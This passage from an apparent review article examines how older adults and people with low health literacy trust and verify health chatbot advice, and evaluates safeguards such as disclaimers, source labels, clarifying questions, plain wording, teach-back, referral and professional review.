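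People's trust in chatbots may also depend on how well they understand the technology. In a preregistered experiment with 500 people, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, used two questions to test participants' understanding of language models. Among those who had seen only a generic disclaimer, people with a poorer understanding of the models trusted them more for health information and were more confident that they could decide when to rely on them. Detailed information about risks lowered trust but did not make people more confident about that decision. These results don't apply directly to people with low health literacy, because a person can understand medicine without understanding language models. They do suggest that a retired nurse with good medical knowledge could still expect too much of a chatbot.

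### Confidence in one's own answer

A chatbot may also argue against something the user already believes. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this with 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants considered two versions of a moral problem unrelated to health, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. In the switch version, the person can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge.

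After participants had answered, they watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing for the opposite view, read the text aloud and answered again.

| Changed sides | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The difference between age groups in how many people changed sides could be due to chance. But older people moved further along the rating scale than younger people in the switch problem, even though they had been more confident in their original answers.

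In the footbridge problem, older people who changed sides scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who didn't. There was no such pattern among older people in the switch problem or among younger people in either problem. General trust in AI did not predict who changed sides. People were more likely to change sides if they had found the decision difficult and, in the switch problem, if they had been less sure of their first answer.

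Neither problem has a correct answer, so changing sides isn't a mistake. The experiment had no group that answered twice without hearing an argument, and no group that heard the argument from a person. Some participants might have changed their minds anyway, or in response to any well-organised argument. Only nine of the older participants had used a chatbot before, compared with 47 of the younger ones, so novelty could explain part of the age difference. Reading the argument aloud in front of a researcher may have made it harder to dismiss.

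Still, the results are a reason not to use a questionnaire about trust in AI to predict who will defer to a chatbot's advice. People's general opinion of AI may matter less than how sure they are about the specific question they are answering.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants gave an answer and then received a model's advice. Those who never found out who had been right did not learn to rely less on a poor model. By the last rounds, participants changed their minds after the model's advice 89% of the time if they had started with low confidence and 44% if they had started with high confidence. They largely stopped relying on a consistently unhelpful model only when they were already very confident and also learned the correct answers. Their reliance then fell to 21%, which was not significantly above chance.

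These experiments did not focus on older adults, but health questions often create similar conditions. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar symptom has little confidence in their own view and may never learn whether the chatbot was right. After 12 years on warfarin, a person has better grounds to disagree with a chatbot about diet, and regular blood tests give them some feedback. People with low health literacy might more often be in the first situation. But many people with poor skills are confident, and their confidence protects them only when they are right.

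### Who checks an answer

The most detailed survey on checking suggests that people with higher eHealth literacy check advice more, but it measured only intentions. *Modeling Behavioral Determinants of Following and Verifying AI-Generated Health Advice* (Alhur and Alnasser, 2026) surveyed 487 Saudi adults between March and June 2025, all of whom had used AI for health purposes. Participants rated their own eHealth literacy, their confidence with technology, how much mental effort AI answers demanded, how likely they were to verify advice, and how likely they were to follow it without checking.

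The table gives standardised coefficients for the intention to verify. Each coefficient is the change in intention, in standard deviations, when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Factor | Change in intention to verify |
|---|---|
| eHealth literacy | +0.36 |
| Confidence with technology | +0.25 |
| Mental effort | −0.27 |

Greater mental effort was also associated with a stronger intention to follow advice without checking it (+0.29), though the link was weaker among people who were confident with technology. The results fit the argument that people check less when checking is harder for them. They also suggest that a long, dense answer could discourage checking.

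The links may look stronger than they are, because every measure was a self-rating. Three quarters of respondents agreed that they could identify errors in AI advice, but nobody tested whether they could. People who see themselves as careful and capable are likely to say both that they can evaluate information and that they would verify it. The studies of web searches showed that people often describe checks they don't make. About two thirds of the sample were aged 25 to 44 and three quarters had a degree, so the survey mostly leaves out older people and those with little schooling.

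Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people planned to seek a second opinion in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment. The share of participants who said they would seek one ranged from 50% to 89% for the seven answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% for the other eight. Among the answers with a disclaimer, the share was highest for the wrong answer that dismissed heartburn and lowest for a correct answer about a rash. People probably responded more to the advice and the symptom than to the disclaimer.

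However, the experiment could not isolate the effect of disclaimers because their wording varied, everyone saw the conversations in the same order, and the researchers did not show each answer both with and without a disclaimer.

Interviews give a better idea of how older people check chatbot advice in practice. For *Dialoguing with algorithms* (2026), Lin, Fu and colleagues spoke to 16 people aged 64 to 78 at a community health centre in eastern China in late 2025. All had at least two chronic illnesses and had recently used a Chinese chatbot such as DeepSeek or Doubao for health questions.

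Participants with higher eHealth literacy often checked important advice and accepted simpler information. When a chatbot told P11, a 71-year-old man, that he could take a certain medicine, he remembered his doctor's warning about his kidneys. He reread the drug's instructions and asked a community doctor before taking it. P5, a 70-year-old woman, trusted explanations of what medical tests were for but always asked a doctor about important matters. Her approach is sensible if she knows which questions are dangerous.

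Participants with lower health literacy tended to either trust or distrust the chatbot completely. P8, a 74-year-old man with a primary school education, couldn't understand the medical terms in the chatbot's answers. He once followed its advice to adjust his blood pressure pills without asking anybody and felt dizzy afterwards. He concluded that all medical advice from AI was untrustworthy and said he never opened the chatbot again.

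P8 first trusted the chatbot completely, then not at all. He may have followed bad advice, although dizziness can also occur when blood pressure treatment is appropriate. Either way, one bad experience taught him that the chatbot could be wrong but not how to tell when, and it led him to reject all the chatbot's answers, including any that might have been useful.

Checking also depended on how other people reacted. P16's family doctor recommended reliable apps and warned her about privacy, which made her more confident. When P6 asked a community doctor about a test that a chatbot had recommended, the doctor replied, "Do you believe it or me?" P6 did not dare to mention AI to him again. Asking a doctor usually requires less reading than checking a leaflet, but it can embarrass patients, which may be enough to stop them.

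The interviews can't show how common these reactions are. Lin and colleagues chose participants for variety, not to represent older people in general, and judged literacy from what participants said instead of testing it. Age and literacy also overlap in this group. P8's reaction might reflect his limited schooling, his age, his inexperience with chatbots or how frightened he was that afternoon.

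### How the results fit the four predictions

Older adults and people with low health literacy might trust chatbots more overall, base their trust less on whether answers are accurate, trust chatbots either completely or not at all, or use them less. Distinguishing between these predictions requires a study with enough people from the relevant group, a good measure of health literacy, and a mix of right and wrong answers, but none of the main studies has all three.

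| Study | Older adults | Measure of health literacy | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vordenberg and colleagues | All 1,245 participants | One self-rating | No |
| Denecke and Gabarron | 19 aged 55 or over | One self-rating | Yes |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Not the focus | None | Yes |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 19 aged 51 or over | None | Yes |
| Tamura and colleagues | 74 aged 65 or over | None, but ten cognitive tests | No correct answer |
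| Alhur and Alnasser | Few | Self-rated eHealth literacy | No |
| Lin and colleagues | All 16 participants | Researchers' impression | No |

There is some evidence that older people with low health literacy trust AI more overall, as they were more willing to stop a medicine on an app's advice. But the Chinese survey of 30,054 adults found that people who rated their health literacy higher trusted it more. The two studies measured different things, and a person may give chatbots a low trust score but still follow a specific recommendation, particularly if it means taking one less tablet. The medicines survey can't show whether older adults as a whole trust AI more than younger people do, because it included nobody under 65.

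Lower sensitivity to accuracy is the most dangerous possibility, but it has the least direct evidence. The Indian health workers often trusted incorrect answers from the chatbot they liked best, and heavy AI users were poor at telling correct texts from altered ones. Neither experiment compared people by health literacy or age. The clearest evidence that low health literacy reduces sensitivity still comes from the 2004 Atlanta study of web pages about HIV.

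All-or-nothing trust fits the interviews, but at most 15% of Denecke and Gabarron's younger, more confident sample can have shown it. Only 13 of the 115 participants accepted the wrong answer about heartburn, so at most 13 can have accepted all five wrong answers. Only four rejected one of the right answers about chest pain, so at most four can have rejected every right answer. All-or-nothing trust could be much more common among people like P8, whom an online recruitment platform is unlikely to reach.

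The best-supported finding about older adults, based mostly on surveys, is that they use health chatbots less. This lower use may also distort the other results. Lin and colleagues interviewed only people who had used a chatbot in the past month, and Alhur and Alnasser surveyed only people who had used one for health. Both studies missed people who gave up on chatbots long ago after a bad experience, so studies of current users probably underestimate how many people reject chatbot advice altogether.

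## Warnings, source labels and other prompts to check

Few people check a chatbot's answers unprompted, so developers add disclaimers, links and statements of uncertainty to encourage checking. The user still has to notice these prompts, understand them, check the answer and recognise any error.

A reminder to check an answer only helps users who notice it, understand it and act on it. Suppose that 75% of users notice it, 80% of those understand it, and half of those act on it, so 30% check the answer. Users like the retired nurse from earlier, who finds 80% of errors when she checks a leaflet, would catch 24% of wrong answers. Users like the 35-year-old man who struggles with reading, and who finds 20% of errors this way, would catch 6%. A more insistent reminder that got everyone who understood it to check would double both figures, but users like him would still miss 88% of errors.

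| Prompt | What the user must notice | What the user must understand | What the user must do | Where weak reading or search skills cause trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer or reminder | Small text near the answer | This particular answer may be wrong for them | Find another source or person | Choosing search words and a reliable page |
| Source label or link | The label | Who the source is | Open the page and compare it with the answer | The page may be harder to read than the answer |
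| Explanation | The reason for the advice | Whether the reason supports the advice | Compare it with known facts | It adds more text to read |
| Statement of uncertainty | A number, phrase or highlighted word | Which part is doubtful | Check that part | Percentages, and turning a doubtful word into a question |
| AI analysis of a claim | The weaknesses it lists | Whether they make the claim false | Weigh the analysis against the claim | Abstract terms in a second text |
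| Training | A situation where the lesson applies | The rule | Remember it months later | Courses and checklists often involve a lot of reading |

### A reminder and source labels for older people in China

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two of these prompts together. Between May and September 2025, they surveyed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over (average age about 68), recruited through community centres, clinic waiting rooms and WeChat groups. Each participant saw screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a travel or service decision and one about poor sleep and daytime tiredness.

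Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw screenshots with two additions below the answer. One was a row of labels such as "authoritative source A". The other was a short panel with a warning that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for the individual, and a recommendation to consult authoritative sources and seek professional advice.

| Outcome | Plain screen | Labels and reminder | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
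|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to check (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 | +0.29 (0.13 to 0.46) |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.03) |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) |
| Understanding of the answer (0–8) | 6.32 | 6.33 | −0.13 (−0.43 to 0.16) |
| Mental effort (0–10) | 3.96 | 3.56 | −0.35 (−0.76 to 0.07) |
| Opened a source note | 27% | 42% | Odds 1.76 times as high (0.95 to 3.27) |

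The additions made people somewhat more inclined to check the answer, with no sign that they made it harder to understand. This result is more encouraging than that of Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, in which disclaimers had no consistent effect on plans to seek a second opinion. But participants saw advice in the panel to consult authoritative sources and professionals, then answered a questionnaire about whether they would do so, so some may have just repeated the advice.

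The researchers recorded only one action, opening the source note. This took one tap and revealed a brief, neutral panel, so it measured curiosity more than checking. The difference was also uncertain, since the true effect could be anywhere from a slight decrease in the odds to a tripling.

Yu and colleagues named no real source in the labels, to avoid suggesting that anyone had verified the answer. Participants therefore didn't have to do the hardest part of using a source, which is checking the answer against it. With a real link, the woman who takes warfarin would have to open a page about painkillers, find the sentence about blood thinners and decide whether the chatbot had reported it correctly. The word "authoritative" on a label might even reassure someone who never opens the source. Perceived trustworthiness fell slightly in this experiment. The reminder may have caused this, but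 the researchers tested it only in combination with the labels.

Neither answer contained an error, so the experiment couldn't show whether the prompts helped people reject bad advice. The researchers report an improvement in a "trust calibration index", which subtracts the intention to check from the intention to rely. When every answer is right, people can score better on this index by being cautious, even though that caution may be unnecessary. Wary user B would probably score better than trusting user A, although the two are equally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

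Each participant also saw only two static screenshots. Of the people who saw the labels, 75% said they had noticed a source prompt, but so did 15% of those whose screens had none. Some people in the first group may also have said yes without noticing one, so the true share was probably somewhat below 75%. It could be much lower among people who have already seen the same panel under hundreds of answers.

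The researchers did not measure health literacy, so these results are only about older adults. The effect on the intention to check was about the same however people rated their own digital skills. However, a third of participants had help from a relative or interviewer, who could read the reminder aloud, and a spoken warning is harder to overlook than small print. Among the 134 people who answered alone, the effect was 0.22 points and could have been due to chance, partly because the group was smaller.

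General warnings about a source may do little to reduce how much people rely on its information. In an experiment with 620 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that discrediting an AI source in advance did not significantly reduce reliance on its false text, but correcting the false claim afterwards did. *Generative AI and health misinformation* reports that labelling content as AI-generated doesn't reliably make people think it is less accurate. Corrections address specific errors, so a developer can only supply one after somebody has found the mistake.

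### Official and friendly wording

The tone of an answer can also prompt people to check it. In August 2024, Wadhwa and colleagues showed four chatbot styles to the 61 Indian community health workers mentioned earlier. Each worker chose between the styles two at a time, then said whether she would follow the advice in four mock conversations. Half of the answers were wrong. Some questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine, and others involved conflict, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth that the mother wants.

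| Style | Comparisons won, out of 61 | Right answers followed, routine | Wrong answers followed, routine | Right answers followed, conflict | Wrong answers followed, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 22 | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| Statistics about colleagues | 36 | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| Stories about a colleague | 53 | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Voice of the health department | 11 | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

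The workers followed wrong answers at least as often as right ones when the answers were written as stories, their favourite style. With the official voice, which they liked least, they rejected nearly all the wrong answers and still followed about nine out of ten right ones, so their sensitivity to accuracy was about 80 points. This is like the difference between user A and user C, and much better than general suspicion.

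However, the rate for the official style is based on only 25 wrong answers. The workers followed one of the 11 to routine questions and one of the 14 to questions about conflict. If they had followed three more, the combined rate would have risen from 8% to 20%. That would still be far below the 94% for stories, so the ranking is more convincing than the exact percentages.

Besides making workers pause, the official wording may have given them a claim that was easier to check. One wrong answer in the official style said that health department guidelines told workers not to insist if a family refused a hospital birth. These workers had studied the official training material and could recognise this as false. The friendly version said that a colleague had stopped counselling such a family, which might well be true even though it was a bad example to follow.

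Patients at home have usually never read the guidelines, so they could not compare an official voice with what they remember, and it might make a wrong answer sound authoritative. The result therefore applies best to people with relevant training, even if they have little formal education. Of the workers in the study, 13% had no more than a middle school education, 69% had between a middle and high school education, and 18% had a degree. Their average age was 41, and the researchers did not measure their health literacy.

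The official style could also be difficult for weak readers. One worker complained that it was too formal and heavy for the field, where she didn't want long paragraphs. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest a friendly voice for general questions and an official one, with the guideline displayed, for topics like doses and referrals. They haven't yet tested whether switching between voices works.

### Explanations for older adults

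An explanation can help someone check advice if it includes a fact the person can verify. But its tone can increase trust without adding evidence. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 Americans, aged 66 on average, illustrated stories in which a voice assistant gave an older man reminders and emergency alerts and explained each one. A warm version and a blunt one cited the same facts, but the warm one said that it "thought a reminder now might be helpful", while the blunt one told him to take the rubbish out now.

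Participants who heard the warm version reported more trust in Robin and more willingness to rely on it, but did not think it more intelligent. The study did not vary Robin's accuracy or observe what people did, so it can't show whether warmth led to overreliance. Still, a kind tone doesn't indicate whether the advice is right. Mathur and colleagues recommend warm explanations because older people value respect, and some participants found the blunt assistant rude or condescending. The results from India are a reason to test warm explanations with wrong advice before adopting them.

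In emergencies, participants were more willing to rely on Robin when it cited current sensor readings than when it cited earlier conversations, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. There was no clear difference for routine reminders. Some participants said they liked being able to verify the sensor data. Someone who hears that the stove is on can go and check, without reading or searching the web. A chatbot could similarly ask the woman with back pain to look for the word "warfarin" on her tablet boxes before she takes ibuprofen.

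Explanations may do little to expose errors if they give people no way to check the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice that did not focus on older adults, people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. Explanations improved decisions overall by 2 to 4 percentage points, but they did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

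*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported relying more on an AI system used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −.29). One participant checked the evidence because "I didn't trust it". Links to evidence may therefore mostly attract people who are already suspicious, although the correlation can't show whether greater reliance or lower use of evidence came first.

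Older people do not necessarily accept explanations more readily than younger people. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), older users marked down misleading explanations more than younger users did, though few participants were 65 or over.

### Statements of uncertainty

Unlike a disclaimer, a statement of uncertainty can vary from one answer to the next. It helps only if the stated uncertainty is higher for answers that are more likely to be wrong and the user knows how to respond to it.

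*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. Many participants took the display as a signal to slow down and cross-check. Some found that marking individual words helped them see what to check, while others found the marks distracting and the text harder to read. Twenty-one participants saw uncertainty information but did not check the answer, some because they trusted the AI.

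Some participants also noticed that the AI's certainty did not always match the quality of its answers. This is a serious problem for health advice. In the psychiatric emergency test described earlier, chatbots reported high confidence every time they underestimated an emergency.

Adults who couldn't work out a percentage from the ice cream label might also struggle to decide what "70% confident" means for a chest pain. If a chatbot highlights a drug name to signal doubt, the user has to work out whether the doubt concerns the drug itself, the dose or the drug's effect on another illness.

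A reliable indicator could still help with errors that people can't feel. Meng and colleagues studied older Chinese users of health wearables, who had to decide when to believe a reading without reliable information about the sensor's signal quality. An instruction to tighten the strap and measure again might be more useful to them than a percentage, because they would know how to respond.

### AI analyses of suspicious claims

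People can also ask a chatbot to help them judge a health claim found elsewhere. Peng, Meng and Ling (2024), in *The media literacy dilemma*, tested whether such help made people better at spotting misinformation. Their 139 participants read two true articles and two false ones, including a claim that cashews could replace prescription drugs for depression. One group also read ChatGPT 3.5's analysis of the persuasive tactics in each article, such as personal stories or misused scientific evidence. Another group had a checklist from the US National Library of Medicine, and a third had no help.

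The ChatGPT analyses made people worse at judging the false articles. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of those articles at about 3.2 with the analyses and 2.7 without help. People who saw the analyses were no better at judging the true articles than people without help. There was no clear difference between the analyses and the checklist.

The researchers had removed errors from the analyses, so mistakes by ChatGPT can't explain the result. They suggest that people distrusted ChatGPT or disliked an AI telling them what to think. The analyses may also have been hard to use, since true articles contain stories and strong language too. That would explain why the analyses didn't help, but not why they did harm.

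Only 31 people remained in the ChatGPT group, partly because the researchers excluded 13 who failed a comprehension test on the analyses. About three in ten people originally in that group therefore couldn't use the tool as intended, even though 81% of the final sample had some college education. People with low health literacy might have found it even harder. Peng and colleagues also found that people with better information skills considered such tools more useful, so those who most need help may be the least likely to seek it. The study doesn't report participants' ages and can't show how older adults would respond.

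Fact checks have had mixed results. In *MisinfoEval* (2024), explanations from GPT-4 made people more accurate at judging posts in a simulated social media feed. But *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* found that AI fact checks did not significantly improve people's ability to judge political headlines, even though the AI correctly identified 90% of the false ones. Fact checks written by humans did help. When the AI labelled true headlines false, people believed them less.

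Current models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4, so a second opinion from a chatbot is now more useful. But someone who can't judge the first answer may have to take the second on trust too.

### Teaching people to check

Training aims to give people skills they can use with any answer. Hu, Liu and colleagues combined earlier studies in *Prevalence and intervention strategies of health misinformation among older adults* and found that interventions against health misinformation had a significant effect among older adults. It is less clear how well the usual lessons apply to chatbots.

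Many courses teach people to look for misspellings, awkward layouts, dates and sources, according to *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, an interview study with older adults. Spelling and layout are little help in spotting a wrong chatbot answer, which is usually well spelled and neatly laid out. *An integrative systematic review on interventions to improve layperson’s ability* describes a programme that introduced older adults to health websites with .gov, .com, .org and .edu addresses. Knowing about these sites could help someone choose where to check a chatbot's answer, but it wouldn't help them decide whether the answer needs checking.

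Training can also make people doubt accurate information. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* tested tips for recognising cancer news that is biased, exaggerated, amateur, meant to sell something or taken out of context. US adults who received health-focused tips became more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate news. If the same happened with a chatbot that is usually right, users would reject many correct answers along with the few wrong ones.

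*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews two studies that used formats that could suit people who struggle with reading. In a randomised trial of 250 US parents, those given a story-based podcast about judging health claims thought more critically about such claims than the control group and preferred treatments with better evidence. In the other, 483 WhatsApp users became better at identifying health misinformation after watching educational videos about checks such as inspecting links and looking for "forwarded" labels. The review does not describe either group as older or as having low health literacy, and it gives no follow-up results, so it is unclear how long the gains lasted.

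Longer courses may not be necessary. Peng and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which media literacy training lasting a few minutes worked about as well as training spread over up to eight weeks. Games had larger effects than other formats. But the comparison of training lengths doesn't show how long people remembered what they had learned.

Checklists can help people who forget, if the lists are short enough to use. *Development of a Validated Lay Checklist (Info Without Side Effects)* criticises existing tools as too long and complicated for the public, and describes a new one that people can use without training. The new checklist is for websites, so a chatbot user would first have to find a relevant page. *Development and effectiveness evaluation of an interactive e-learning environment* describes a planned trial of lessons for cancer patients that combine short videos and pictures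 with text read aloud. This makes the lessons easier to follow, but the advice is still to compare several websites.

Someone who finds that too difficult might learn a simpler rule, such as ringing a pharmacist before changing a dose. They could follow it without spotting a mistake in the chatbot's answer, as long as they remembered to ring. A trial would have to retest participants months later to find out whether they still remember to.

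## Safeguards that do not depend on the user's checking

Warnings, labels and training leave the user to find errors. Other safeguards give that task to the chatbot, a professional or relative, or the developer, who may face legal penalties.

### Chatbots that ask before they answer

People often leave out details that a doctor would ask for, and most chatbots don't ask. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's attempt to change this by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask for missing information. Its questions appeared in one column and its best answer so far in another. In the main experiment, 130 US adults discussed a health question of their own with both this version and the ordinary one, in random order and without knowing which was which.

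The new version's first reply included a specific question in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for the ordinary version. Participants found the new version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which version to use next time. Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the new version and 3.3 with the ordinary one, so the questions took users some extra time.

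A conversation from the earlier interviews shows how questions can bring out a missing fact. A 40-year-old man asked only what platelet count was normal. The chatbot asked three questions at once, including one about medicines, and he answered only the first. He did not mention hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers the platelet count, until his fifth message. The chatbot then mixed up the order of his two test results and told him the count was rising. He pointed out that it had fallen, but a patient less sure of the results might have believed the chatbot.

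Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction rather than accuracy, and their main experiment included few people from either group. Only eight participants said they were over 60, 61% had a degree, and just six rated their confidence in filling out medical forms as low as "slightly confident". The layout might also suit older people less well. In the interviews, a 75-year-old woman preferred everything in one column because it was less confusing. In another round, only one participant directly answered the chatbot's questions, partly because the questions were hidden in long answers. One short question at a time would probably be easier for people with weak working memory or reading skills.

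A chatbot's questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 adults aged 19 to 48 use a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat. The chatbot first asked half of them two questions. Everybody received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two answers that each broke one requirement.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
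|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Sensitivity to accuracy hardly changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them), so people mainly became more accepting. Some of that was reasonable, because answers fitted their preferences better after the questions. But they accepted 60% of wrong answers when the mistake concerned a subject the chatbot had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. The woman who takes warfarin could run into this problem if a chatbot asks whether she prefers tablets or a gel, then recommends ibuprofen tablets without taking her blood thinner into account.

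If the same figures applied to health, people would follow fewer wrong answers only if the chatbot's questions made wrong answers more than a quarter less common (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75). That seems achievable when most errors come from missing facts, but not when the chatbot has the facts and misjudges them.

### Simpler wording

Developers could also make plain language the default, with short sentences, everyday words and the most important instruction first. For *Evaluating the readability, quality, and reliability of responses* (2025), Kara, Ozduran and colleagues entered common search terms about a spinal disease into GPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity in late 2024. All three chatbots' answers were above the reading level recommended for patients, that of an 11- or 12-year-old. Those models are now old, and the researchers didn't ask for simpler wording. But most of the older users in Pew's survey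 did not find chatbots' health information very easy to understand.

Simpler wording may make a wrong answer more convincing. The University of Cologne reports that people understood simple video summaries of research better than complex ones, but also found them more credible and felt more able to judge the research themselves. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which 73 Germans, aged 34 on average, read articles about medical claims. The researchers concluded that articles that are easy to understand can discourage people from consulting an expert. But *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, a survey experiment with 1,192 people, did not find these harmful effects when it varied the amount of jargon in a text.

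The larger study's results on jargon are reassuring, though a text without jargon can still be oversimplified. None of the three studies focused on people with low health literacy.

Plain wording may be worth using even if it makes people less critical. Suppose that 95 of 100 answers are right, and that plain wording raises the share of answers a user follows by 20 percentage points, for both right and wrong answers. The user then follows 19 more right answers and one more wrong one. That is a good trade-off for questions about colds, but perhaps not for questions about blood thinners, where the one wrong answer could be fatal. Chatbots that use plain wording therefore need stronger safeguards on the most dangerous subjects.

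### Asking people to say it back

In teach-back, a nurse or doctor asks patients to explain in their own words what they have just heard. The clinician corrects any misunderstanding and asks again. The clinician treats a wrong answer as a sign that the explanation was unclear, not as a failure by the patient.

Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, reviewed 20 studies and found benefits in 19, though they rated seven of the studies as weak. Two of the stronger trials cover the two groups separately:

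- Among 408 emergency department patients with low health literacy, those who received teach-back better understood their medicines, self-care and follow-up instructions. They were about 35 on average.
- Among 260 nursing home residents in China, aged 79 on average, those who received teach-back scored 110 on a health literacy measure immediately afterwards, compared with 75 for the others.

The gains from teach-back may not last. In a study of 171 people with diabetes, teach-back improved recall immediately after a lesson but not two weeks later.

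*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026), a newer review of nine randomised trials, finds that teach-back is best supported for medicine dosing, with moderately certain evidence that it helps parents give safer doses. But the dosing trials combined teach-back with aids such as pictures and special syringes, so teach-back's own contribution is unclear. Understanding an instruction also doesn't guarantee a better outcome. In one study described in *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, patients who gave correct teach-back answers in hospital were not significantly less likely to be readmitted within 30 days.

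A chatbot could at least use teach-back consistently, which clinicians often fail to do. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that a group of junior doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time.

But teach-back shows only whether the user understood the chatbot's answer, not whether the answer was right. Restating a wrong dose in their own words may even help users remember it. Typing a summary would also be hard for the 35-year-old man who struggles with reading, although he could say it aloud.

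### A question about ibuprofen

These measures can work together. Suppose the woman who takes warfarin asks whether she can have ibuprofen for her back. An ordinary answer might be:

> Ibuprofen can relieve back pain. Adults usually take 200–400 mg every four to six hours with food, up to 1,200 mg a day. It may be unsuitable for people with kidney disease, heart failure or a history of stomach ulcers, or for those taking anticoagulants.

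Every sentence is true, but the dose comes before the warning, and she has to work out that the warning applies to her because warfarin is an anticoagulant.

A safer chatbot would hold back the dose and first ask what other medicines she takes, suggesting that she read the names from the boxes. After she mentioned warfarin, it could reply:

> Do not take ibuprofen. Taking it with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Ring your pharmacist today and ask which painkiller is safe for you.

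The chatbot would then ask what she plans to do. If she says she will take just one tablet with food, it can explain that food doesn't remove the risk of bleeding. If she can't find the boxes, it should tell her to wait until a pharmacist has checked.

A healthy person who takes no medicines has to answer only one extra question, but the number grows as the chatbot checks for rarer dangers. For example, a careful chatbot would ask people with back pain whether they have new trouble passing urine, because the combination can be an emergency. At some point people will stop answering, so developers need to put the questions about the most serious dangers first.

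### Sending people to a person

For some questions, a chatbot could stop advising and direct the user to a particular service. This doesn't require the user to notice an error, but it does depend on the chatbot recognising the danger. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, for example, did not always appear when it should have. A list of dangerous subjects isn't enough, because a request that looks administrative can mention a symptom that may need medical attention. The scoring instructions for *PatientAgentBench* give the example of a patient who asks for a repeat prescription because of a fever.

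A cautious rule also produces many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 questions concern emergencies, a rule that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will refer 117 people for urgent care, 98 of whom don't need it.

An unnecessary hospital trip may take up an afternoon for an insured person who lives nearby, but it could cost an uninsured person hundreds of dollars or require a day's travel from someone in a remote area. After two false alarms, either might ignore the third warning. They may also have gone to a chatbot because they couldn't get care. In a KFF poll cited by Hua and colleagues, 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

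Routing can cost less if it has several levels, with an ambulance for a suspected stroke and a free nurse line or pharmacist for a question about doses. "See your doctor" is little help to someone who has no doctor. A phone number, the opening hours, the likely cost and the nearest alternative would be more useful. The chatbot could also write a summary for the clinician, so that a patient with weak memory or reading skills would not have to explain everything again. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tests such a handover.

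### Review by a professional

A doctor, nurse or pharmacist could check the chatbot's answer before the user acts on it. Older adults were more willing to follow an app's advice about medicines when a doctor had approved it, so this review could reduce underreliance as well as catch errors. But if the reviewer approves answers without reading them properly, people will follow more of them even though the answers are no better.

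Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 patients, 17 family caregivers and 14 nurses in China in 2025 for *Integrating AI-Powered Chatbots Into Patient Education*. All three groups thought chatbots could help teach patients about their illness but had doubts about the chatbots' accuracy. The researchers recommend that nurses oversee the chatbots, though the nurses worried about having more to explain and more to be responsible for. The patients' average age was 38, so the interviews mostly don't reflect older people's views, but the study identifies older patients' limited digital skills as a major barrier.

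If professionals spent three minutes reviewing each answer, 1,000 answers would take 50 hours. If only 5% of the answers involved starting, stopping or changing a medicine, reviewing just those would take two and a half hours. Someone who asks at midnight might still have to wait until morning, so the chatbot would need to give a safe instruction for the meantime, such as whether to take the next tablet. Users should also know beforehand that a stranger may read what they write, since many older people are uneasy about sharing health information with an AI tool.

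### Help from family

A relative can read a leaflet aloud, ring the pharmacy or remember a medicine the user forgot to mention. This help costs the health service nothing and may be the only help available at night. But it isn't always an independent check. Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 caregivers, and 12 had used chatbots themselves. A daughter who puts her mother's question to the same chatbot may get the same mistake.

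Relatives and friends can also make a chatbot's advice worse. In the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, remarks from family or friends who played down the symptoms shifted its advice in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care.

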